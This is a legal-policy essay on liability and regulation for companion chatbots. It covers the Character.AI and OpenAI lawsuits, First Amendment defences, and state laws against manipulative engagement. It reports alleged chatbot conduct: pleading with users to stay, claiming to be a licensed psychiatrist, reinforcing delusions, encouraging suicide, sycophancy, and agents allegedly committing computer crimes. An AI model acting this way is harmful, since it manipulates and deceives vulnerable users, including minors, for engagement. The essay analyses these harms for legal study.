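*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. FIRE wanted a higher court to correct Judge Conway's ruling. But in January 2026, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Mondaq notes that the Garcia case settled before the court reached the merits of the product claims. The speech question also remained unresolved.

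Other families kept suing. In August 2026, the law firm Gibbs Mura filed a new case against Character.ai, its founders and Google. On 12 October, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hoped to sell the business by early December and said it would otherwise close the platform. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

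A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and injured users then have to share what is left with other creditors. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may therefore encourage plaintiffs to look for a larger company behind a small chatbot maker.

### The case for protection

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the most useful precedent for the companies. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, reasoning that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. A conversation with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character also does this.

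The Court also refused to let California create a new category of unprotected speech just because the state thought the speech harmful. It was not persuaded by the psychological evidence, which showed correlation rather than causation and effects about as large as those of cartoons. If judges assess a law against manipulative chatbots the same way, the four-week trials of loneliness and attachment will probably not be enough to uphold it.

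Judges had been dismissing similar suits for decades. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim that three television networks had addicted a boy to violence and so led him to kill a neighbour. In a commentary on Garcia's case, AEI finds "a mountain of case-law precedent" for the company's position. It also explains that the company invoked its users' rights because the court order Garcia wanted would have changed how the chatbots worked, and people who enjoyed them would have lost something they had chosen to read.

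This argument works even if a chatbot has nothing of its own to express. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who might want to read the propaganda, and did not consider whether the foreign governments that sent it had rights too.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that there is also a human speaker, because developers make "indisputably expressive decisions" when they train a model. The majority in *Moody* partly supports this, since it treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression. A developer who trains a chatbot to be blunt, cheerful or politically neutral seems to make a similar choice. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that only give users what their past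 behaviour suggests they want. A companion chatbot that has learned to say whatever keeps each user talking seems closer to those feeds.

The First Amendment can also weaken a right that courts have accepted, as it did with the tort of publicising private facts. In 1983 a Florida newspaper printed the full name of a woman who had reported a rape. A reporter had copied it from a police report that officers had mistakenly left in their press room. A man then phoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape the woman again, and the woman moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to serve an interest of the highest order. Justice White complained in dissent that the ruling would leave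 little of the tort.

### The case against protection

None of these precedents is a perfect match. A companion chatbot's pleas for one lonely person to stay contribute nothing to public debate, unlike the newspaper's crime report in *Florida Star*. The Supreme Court gives speech on purely private matters less protection but has never said exactly how much less.

Television networks and game studios also sent the same material to everyone. A chatbot answers one person, and may know that this person is 14 or has mentioned suicide. Courts have sometimes punished people for what they said privately to a vulnerable person. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the part of a statute that made it a crime merely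 to encourage or advise suicide.

Another argument against protection is that a chatbot's output has no human author. Nobody at Character Technologies decided that a chatbot should ask Sewell to be faithful. FIRE replies that developers express themselves through training. That argument could hurt companies in other lawsuits, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression will find it harder to convince a jury that it had nothing to do with them.

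Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute if the words belong to a category that the law already regulates:

- **Fraud** has never had constitutional protection. A false claim to be a licensed therapist could count if a company made it knowingly to get a customer's money.
- **Commercial speech**, such as an advertisement, has less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading. A chatbot that offers an upgrade after a user mentions crying is advertising. "Please don't go" in the middle of a conversation probably isn't, even though the company profits when the user stays. Newspapers also make money from their readers' attention, and they have full protection.
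- **Professional advice** is something states have long controlled, through licences and malpractice suits. Lawmakers might therefore want to treat a chatbot that gives emotional support like a therapist.

The Supreme Court made the comparison with therapists less useful on 31 March 2026, when it decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. A Colorado counsellor who used only conversation had challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled 8–1 in her favour. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that a law restricting talk therapy because of the counsellor's viewpoint must now pass strict scrutiny. This requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass.

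Critics think the decision misunderstands what therapists do. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court treated a health professional's words as the expression of a viewpoint rather than as part of providing care. Den Haese, in *The First Amendment in Therapy*, expects the decision to significantly affect how states regulate licensed professionals.

The ruling could also make it harder to defend a ban on chatbots pleading with users who try to leave. A company would argue that such a law favours one viewpoint, because it lets a chatbot urge people to log off but not to stay. The state would reply that it is regulating a sales practice, much as it might stop a gym from obstructing cancellations. That reply is convincing when someone is trying to cancel a paid subscription, but less so when someone is ending an evening's conversation with a free chatbot.

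### Why manipulation is harder than design

Conway's distinction between design and ideas works well for a missing age check but badly for manipulation, because there the wrongful conduct is the chatbot's words. Judge Kuhl could tell the jurors in Kaley's case to ignore the posts and videos and consider only features such as endless scrolling. But jurors could not decide whether a chatbot manipulated someone by pleading with them if they had to ignore the pleas.

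One test for telling the two kinds of complaint apart is whether the company could fix the problem without changing what the chatbot says. No court has adopted it, but it predicts fairly well which claims the First Amendment would threaten.

| Complaint | Could the company fix it without changing the words? | The plaintiff's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The app does not check whether users are children | Yes | Good, as a claim about design |
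| The app lets a child talk to a chatbot all night | Yes | Good, as a claim about design |
| A chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist | No | Fairly good, because the claim is false |
| A chatbot offers an upgrade when a user mentions crying | Partly, by changing when the offer appears | Uncertain, because it is commercial speech but may be true |
| A chatbot pleads with a user to stay | No | Poor, unless the company trained it to prolong conversations |
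| A chatbot asks a boy to ignore other women | No | Poor, because it is neither false nor an advertisement |

Conway did not apply the distinction very strictly. She reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". By that reasoning, nearly any complaint about a chatbot's words could be treated as a complaint about its design, since some choice by the developer made the words possible. A court that took her reasoning literally would be abandoning the rule that ideas are not products.

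Some chatbot features also combine product design and speech. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts think chatbots encourage emotional bonds because they seem human, hold long conversations and remember personal information. Memory is a technical feature that a company can switch off, but a chatbot seems human mostly because of what it says.

Plaintiffs may do better if they attack the company's training methods instead of particular sentences. Suppose a company rewards its model during training whenever users keep talking, and the model learns to plead with them to stay. A rule against using time spent as a reward would apply regardless of what the model says, and courts are usually more lenient towards laws that affect speech only indirectly. The company's records would show what it had rewarded. But a state cannot suppress speech by regulating the means of producing it. In 1983 the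 Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

### Product liability for companion chatbots

The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues for using product liability to hold the makers of AI companions responsible for the harm they cause. As with the hypothetical subscriber's claim, a court could ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, instead of asking what anyone intended.

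Product liability is therefore a good way to deal with deaths and serious illnesses, especially where the alleged defect is a missing safeguard. It is less suitable for ordinary manipulation. It usually requires a physical injury, and jurors would have to decide how affectionate a safe chatbot should be, weighing one user's dependency against the comfort that others get from the same warmth. Any verdict would also put pressure on the company to change what it says to all users. A free speech defence is strongest in this situation.

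Section 230 is probably a weaker defence, because it covers what other people post, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the statute for this reason. A company could argue that the user's messages shaped the reply, or that another user created the character. According to Conway's order, Character.AI users could supply a character's name and description, but Garcia alleged that these characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defence also conflicts with the First Amendment argument, because a company cannot easily claim both that a chatbot's words are the company's expression and that somebody else provided them.

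### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of private cases is in San Francisco. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI there on 26 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. Pleading both is a sensible precaution in California, where Kaley won on negligence alone.

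The Raines say that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The defect they allege concerns when the system should stop a conversation, so a jury could agree with the family without deciding which ideas ChatGPT may express.

OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission. The first two points concern causation and the quality of the safeguards. The third may not persuade a jury, since one of the complaints against chatbot companies is that they do little to check whether users are children.

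In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with others as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases, whose plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened people's mental health. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, explains in *Case Update* that the suits concern the model GPT-4o and that the court found they shared legal and factual questions. Sharing preparation should make each case cheaper to bring, which Abraham and White would expect to help a new kind of claim.

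Some of the cases avoid problems the hypothetical subscriber would have. In August 2025 Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate alleges ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, and that OpenAI failed to stop the suit. Adams's estate has sued separately, and its case has joined the coordinated proceeding. Her estate does not allege that she was using ChatGPT, so a jury could hardly blame her for relying on it. Her son's right to receive ChatGPT's replies also seems a poor reason to deny her estate compensation.

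Paul Hebert's case is closer to the subscriber's. Tech Observer reports that Hebert, who has written a book about dependency, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm he says ChatGPT caused him during several months of 2025. He can testify himself, but he will have to persuade a court to compensate him for that harm without a death or an obvious physical injury.

Judges can sometimes act without deciding whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court for protection from a former boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May. The order restricted one person's access without limiting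 what ChatGPT could say.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits against OpenAI, which Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day that eight states sued the company. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father said ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was going to suffer. The words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his sessions.

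Under Conway's test, product liability would not cover harm that came from a philosophical idea, however terrible the result. A family would have a better chance with a complaint about how the system responded to a distressed child. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Mondaq had earlier noted that the court in the Raines' case had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

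### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI also faces suits in a Florida federal court over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton's (2026) *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026.

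Conway's reasoning about negligence would help these plaintiffs, since she thought a company could owe a duty simply because it had released a risky system it could control. But she is a trial judge, so other judges do not have to follow her.

The plaintiffs' best precedent on free speech may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. For the purposes of the motion, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and the plaintiffs would have to argue that a company can be liable when its system gives practical help with a crime, even if the company only failed to prevent it. That argument would do little for victims of manipulation, because messages pleading with a user to keep chatting don't help anyone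 commit a crime.

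## What have legislatures and state attorneys general done already?

Legislators and state attorneys general have acted before courts have decided whether a chatbot's output is a product or protected speech. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July.

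None of the six laws in the table contains a general definition of manipulation. Some forbid influence that leads to serious harm, some list particular techniques, and others mainly require companies to remind users that a chatbot is not a person.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it protects | Intent or harm | Who may enforce it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques or exploitation of vulnerabilities that distort behaviour | Everyone | Significant harm, actual or likely | Regulators | February 2025 |
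| New York companion law | Crisis protocol; notices that the user is not talking to a human | All users of companion chatbots | Neither | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Similar duties, plus limits on sexual content for minors | All users, with extra rules for minors | Plaintiffs must show an injury | Injured people | January 2026 |
| Texas AI chapter | No systems that intentionally aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Intent | Attorney general only | January 2026 |
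| Oregon SB 1546 | No emotional pleas to stay, among other tactics | Minors | Plaintiffs must show a loss or other injury | Injured people only | January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | No "manipulative engagement techniques" | Minors | Private plaintiffs must show a financial or property loss | Attorney general and injured consumers | January 2027 |

For Oregon and Washington, the table covers only the rules about manipulation. Both states also require disclosures and crisis protocols for adults.

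### Bans that depend on the result

The European ban is the broadest. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

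These conditions take the place of a definition of manipulation. A regulator does not have to decide whether a plea is manipulative or affectionate if it does no serious harm. Because a harmful effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm, although its lawyers could argue about what "purposefully" requires.

The same conditions would make it hard to help the hypothetical subscriber whose chatbot pleads with her to stay. A regulator would have to show that the pleas changed her decisions and that losing $1,200 and her friends counts as significant harm. It could rely on what is reasonably likely to happen to users in general, which is easier to prove than what happened to her. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. She could complain to them, but the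 Act gives her no claim for damages.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is much narrower. It bans developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. The section is titled "Manipulation of Human Behavior", but the ban would cover an open instruction to rob a shop and not a chatbot that quietly isolates a lonely user. It probably wouldn't cover most of the suicides in the private lawsuits either, because the families mainly accuse companies of ignoring a danger, not of wanting anyone to die.

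As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* had a second ban, on manipulation "to circumvent informed decision-making". Although its drafters wanted to protect informed decisions, the ban prohibited only the intentional use of deceptive trade practices, which Texas law already defined. The enacted chapter leaves this ban out. Texans probably lost little, since the older law on deceptive practices still applies to AI companies.

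Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the chapter, and the company must first get 60 days to fix the problem. A company that fixes it in that time and documents the fix pays no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York's companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Under *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026), the company must notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of each interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation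 continues.

California took a similar approach in *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). A company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes, including exemptions for some video games and smart speakers.

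Neither state forbids manipulation, so a chatbot that reminds users every three hours that it is not human can still send messages between reminders urging them to stay.

But California lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Federal courts use the same phrase for standing, and state judges will have to decide whether a teenager who lost sleep has suffered such an injury. They will also have to decide how to count violations, a question the Illinois courts faced about fingerprint scans. A child who used a chatbot for just over nine hours without a reminder might have a claim for $1,000 or for $3,000.

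### Lists of forbidden techniques

The 2026 laws in Washington and Oregon come closest to a right against manipulation. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. A technique counts if it causes the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The legislature gave eight examples:

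- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
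- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

This is roughly what Sunstein meant by starting with the worst practices. A judge could recognise several of them from a chat log without any theory of autonomy. For example, the log would show a boy typing that he is going to bed and the chatbot replying that it will be lonely. "Excessive praise" is harder to identify, because friendly teachers also praise children a lot. Companies only have to take reasonable measures, so a single plea to stay does not prove a violation. A plaintiff would also need to know how the company trained and tested the chatbot.

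Oregon's list is shorter. An earlier version prohibited "emotional manipulation", according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*. The enacted provision describes the conduct instead (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). When a minor wants to leave, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating distress or otherwise trying to "arouse guilt or sympathy". It must also guard against unpredictable rewards that maximise engagement, and against false statements about what the chatbot is and can do. These duties apply whenever the company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and a child's mention of homework could give it that reason.

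Legislators seem to have started with the tactics that sound worst, which are not necessarily the most effective. These rules would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!", the reply that annoyed people in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. They might not cover "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest, because it arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. Washington's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it.

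Gluck expects the restrictions on what a chatbot may say to raise First Amendment concerns. Companies could also argue that the restrictions discriminate by viewpoint, an argument that *Chiles v. Salazar* strengthened. Protecting only minors makes the laws easier to defend, but in *Brown* the Supreme Court struck down a violent video game law that also protected only minors.

It also leaves out adult subscribers. JCOTS found reports of serious emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and saw no good reason for policy to distinguish companion chatbots from general ones such as ChatGPT. One Virginia bill would have required chatbot companies with at least 500,000 monthly users to detect when any user was becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. Legislators sent the bill for study instead of passing it. JCOTS has since recommended a simpler rule for users of all ages, which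 would prohibit making it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. JCOTS lists four bills, and none of them, as it summarises them, would ban manipulation in general:

- The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify ages.
- The CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising that a chatbot has a professional licence.
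- The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders.
- The SAFE BOTs Act contains similar rules for minors, but would also stop states from legislating on the same matters.

A company could use the last of these to challenge Washington's law, since both cover breaks and disclosures for minors. The SAFE BOTs Act would also commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which would supply some of the long-term evidence that plaintiffs lack.

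An earlier, much broader attempt to override the states was a provision in a 2025 congressional budget bill that would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Texas governor's office noted this threat when it announced that the governor was signing the Texas law anyway. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

In December 2025 the president issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. An executive order cannot displace a state law as an act of Congress can. But this one exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors as a result. Federal politics, as well as evidence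 about who gets hurt, therefore helps explain the gap in protection for adults.

### What the attorneys general allege

Attorneys general have also used laws that long predate chatbots. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. According to JCOTS, the state alleges that the company released "dangerous, unregulated technology" and used deceptive, addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character called Emilie that allegedly presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

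Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports that the company had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from its chatbots and set up a safety laboratory, which addressed some of these concerns. These steps may help the company argue that no court order is necessary now, but they do not answer claims about what happened earlier. The company's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 is a bigger obstacle to the states. Unlike private plaintiffs, states can usually continue a suit that enforces their own laws after a defendant goes bankrupt, but they cannot simply collect any money they win.

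Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. It alleges that they promoted ChatGPT in a way that led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise and accuracy. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these eight states coordinated their cases and share lawyers, and that large parts of their complaints are identical.

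The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also object to its calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression of safety through its nonprofit origins, an allegedly broken pledge of computing power for safety research, and app ratings that presented ChatGPT as suitable from age 12 or 13. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide and delusions to bad tax advice and weaker critical thinking. The states also complain about the collection of children's data and about AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes.

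The states cite sycophancy and simulated emotion in some OpenAI models as supporting evidence for their allegation, still unproven, that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

OpenAI has denied responsibility in the Raine family's case. In October 2025, while announcing plans to relax ChatGPT's restrictions, Altman wrote that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. OpenAI can also cite *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), which is critical of the industry but describes OpenAI's internal rules as world-leading in their attention to unhealthy relationships with chatbots, though weak on transparency.

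### Why false statements come first

Even if states could prove manipulation, they would have a reason to start with advertising and app ratings, because deception has settled elements. An official generally has to show that a company's statement or conduct was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A court can decide this by comparing what the company told parents with what its staff knew.

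The official doesn't have to find a particular person who believed the statement, or prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. This avoids most of the problems a private plaintiff would face. Evidence of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts may help OpenAI against his parents' lawsuit, but it has little bearing on whether the company misled the public. Arbitration clauses also don't bind the state, and misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection.

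The approach has already worked against a technology company. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta, largely by proving that the company had made misleading statements about safety, and other states' claims led to Meta's proposed settlement in August.

OpenAI's best defence may be that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" are too vague to be false. Courts often dismiss a seller's general praise of its product as puffery, or ordinary exaggeration. This defence is more likely to work for the claim that ChatGPT is reliable than for a specific promise, such as one to devote a stated share of computing power to safety research.

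A victory would punish the company for its statements rather than for its chatbot's behaviour. If a company admitted in its advertising that its companion flatters people and tries to keep them talking, a state would struggle to call the advertising deceptive. The state would then have to argue that the design was unfair, which again raises the questions about harm and causation. Kentucky refers to "deceptive" design, trying to stretch the easier deception claim to cover the harder claim about unfair design.

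Pennsylvania's case is simpler because the alleged lie came from the chatbot, Emilie. A court can establish that Emilie has no medical licence without a study of dependency.

### Will regulation replace a new tort or support one?

Abraham and White would expect this activity to make a new tort less likely, because it provides another remedy. A judge hearing the adult subscriber's case could also infer that legislators considered manipulation and chose to protect only children from it.

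Some proposals would go further and could displace claims people can already bring. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* describes Carolyn Wheeler's proposal that the federal Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. This might make the products safer, but under *Riegel v. Medtronic*, people hurt by a chatbot that had gone through the agency's full approval process could lose many of their state tort claims.

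Wiretapping suggests a different outcome. Congress created a clear duty in the 1968 Wiretap Act, and private plaintiffs enforced it because the Act gave them a fixed sum and their lawyers' fees. Oregon's AI companion law similarly lets victims claim $1,000 per violation. Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* points out that the attorney general has no power to enforce the law, so enforcement depends on victims. The JD Supra commentary *Oregon SB 1546* calls the right to sue "the structural shift", because companies now have to "prevent or pay".

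Washington's law may produce fewer private suits. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer-protection statute, which lets people sue only for injury to their business or property. A girl who bought gifts for her chatbot could recover the money, and a court could triple it, up to $25,000. But if the chatbot was free and she lost only her friends, she probably could not sue under that statute.

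A plaintiff could still use the list of forbidden techniques in an ordinary negligence case. Courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. A jury could then apply the legislature's standard instead of deciding for itself how affectionate a chatbot should be. California's legislators expressly preserved duties and remedies under other laws, but Texas's legislators provided that their chapter gives no basis for a private suit under it "or any other law".

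The effect depends on how legislators wrote each statute. Oregon's resembles the Wiretap Act, while New York's and Texas's rely on officials to enforce them, as the federal wiretapping ban of 1934 did. Officials rarely enforced that ban because they would have had to prosecute the police. Attorneys general have no such conflict with AI companies, but JCOTS warns that they are short of staff and have many other consumer problems to handle.

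None of the five state laws protects adults from emotional pleas, so the case for a new tort to protect adults is as strong as before. Children's cases could still help adults. Children can often avoid arbitration clauses, so judges would see enough of their cases to work out what counts as pleading or isolation, and a later court could apply those answers in an adult's case.

### Regulating the relationship

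Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the usual rules address the wrong danger. The most common requirement in the new laws is a notice that a chatbot is not human, which helps people who might otherwise be confused. Huntington sees a greater danger in people becoming attached to chatbots as they do to one another, Columbia University reports. Fraser and colleagues support her factual claim, reporting that users typically know they are talking to software and become emotionally involved anyway. If so, most users don't need the notice to know that a chatbot is not human.

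Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, looks for a better model in the law on close relationships. Family law assumes that people need to attach to others and that attachment makes them vulnerable, so it supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. She sees a similar imbalance between users and technology companies. She also notes that human therapists need a licence, while companies have sold therapy chatbots without one. Regulators who followed her approach would ask whether users can detach from a chatbot and what protects them from coercion or excessive reliance.

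This explains what is wrong with "Please don't go" better than a theory of deception does, because nobody has to find a lie in it or pretend that the user thought a person was speaking. Huntington's advice to work through the states and begin with minors matches what legislators have since done.

The analogy is a weaker basis for compensating adults. Courts readily intervene in families to protect children or stop violence, but modern judges seldom award damages because one adult kept another emotionally dependent. The heart balm torts came closest to allowing such awards, but legislators abolished most of them, partly because they distrusted courts with such matters. The best reply is that a company selling companionship for a monthly fee has less claim to be left alone than a lover does. Huntington herself accepts that the analogy is imperfect and that the law may need a new category.

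Fraser and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own. They divide the measures into "locks and blocks" (such as age limits and content filters), relational measures against unhealthy attachment, and ways of holding companies accountable. They find that no regime combines all three well. Australia is strong on blocking and accountability but could do more on relational measures. OpenAI does address relationships, but it does little to make itself accountable.

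The Washington and Oregon laws address part of this criticism for minors. They do not address the larger complaint that companies have gained power over people's emotional lives and that lists of specific harms do not limit this power. Fraser and colleagues want providers to owe users a general duty of care, which would cover techniques nobody has thought of yet, including ones that replace the banned pleas.

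It would also revive the worry about justiciability, because a duty to care for someone in a relationship has no obvious limit. Kaley's jury managed to apply negligence, which is also open-ended, but she alleged recognised illnesses. A duty that covered every unhealthy attachment would leave jurors to decide what counts as healthy.

Requiring companies to disclose what their chatbots do could make them more accountable even without such a duty. The reports required so far would reveal little about manipulation. From July 2027, companies must tell California how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts, but not how often their chatbots asked users to stay in a conversation.
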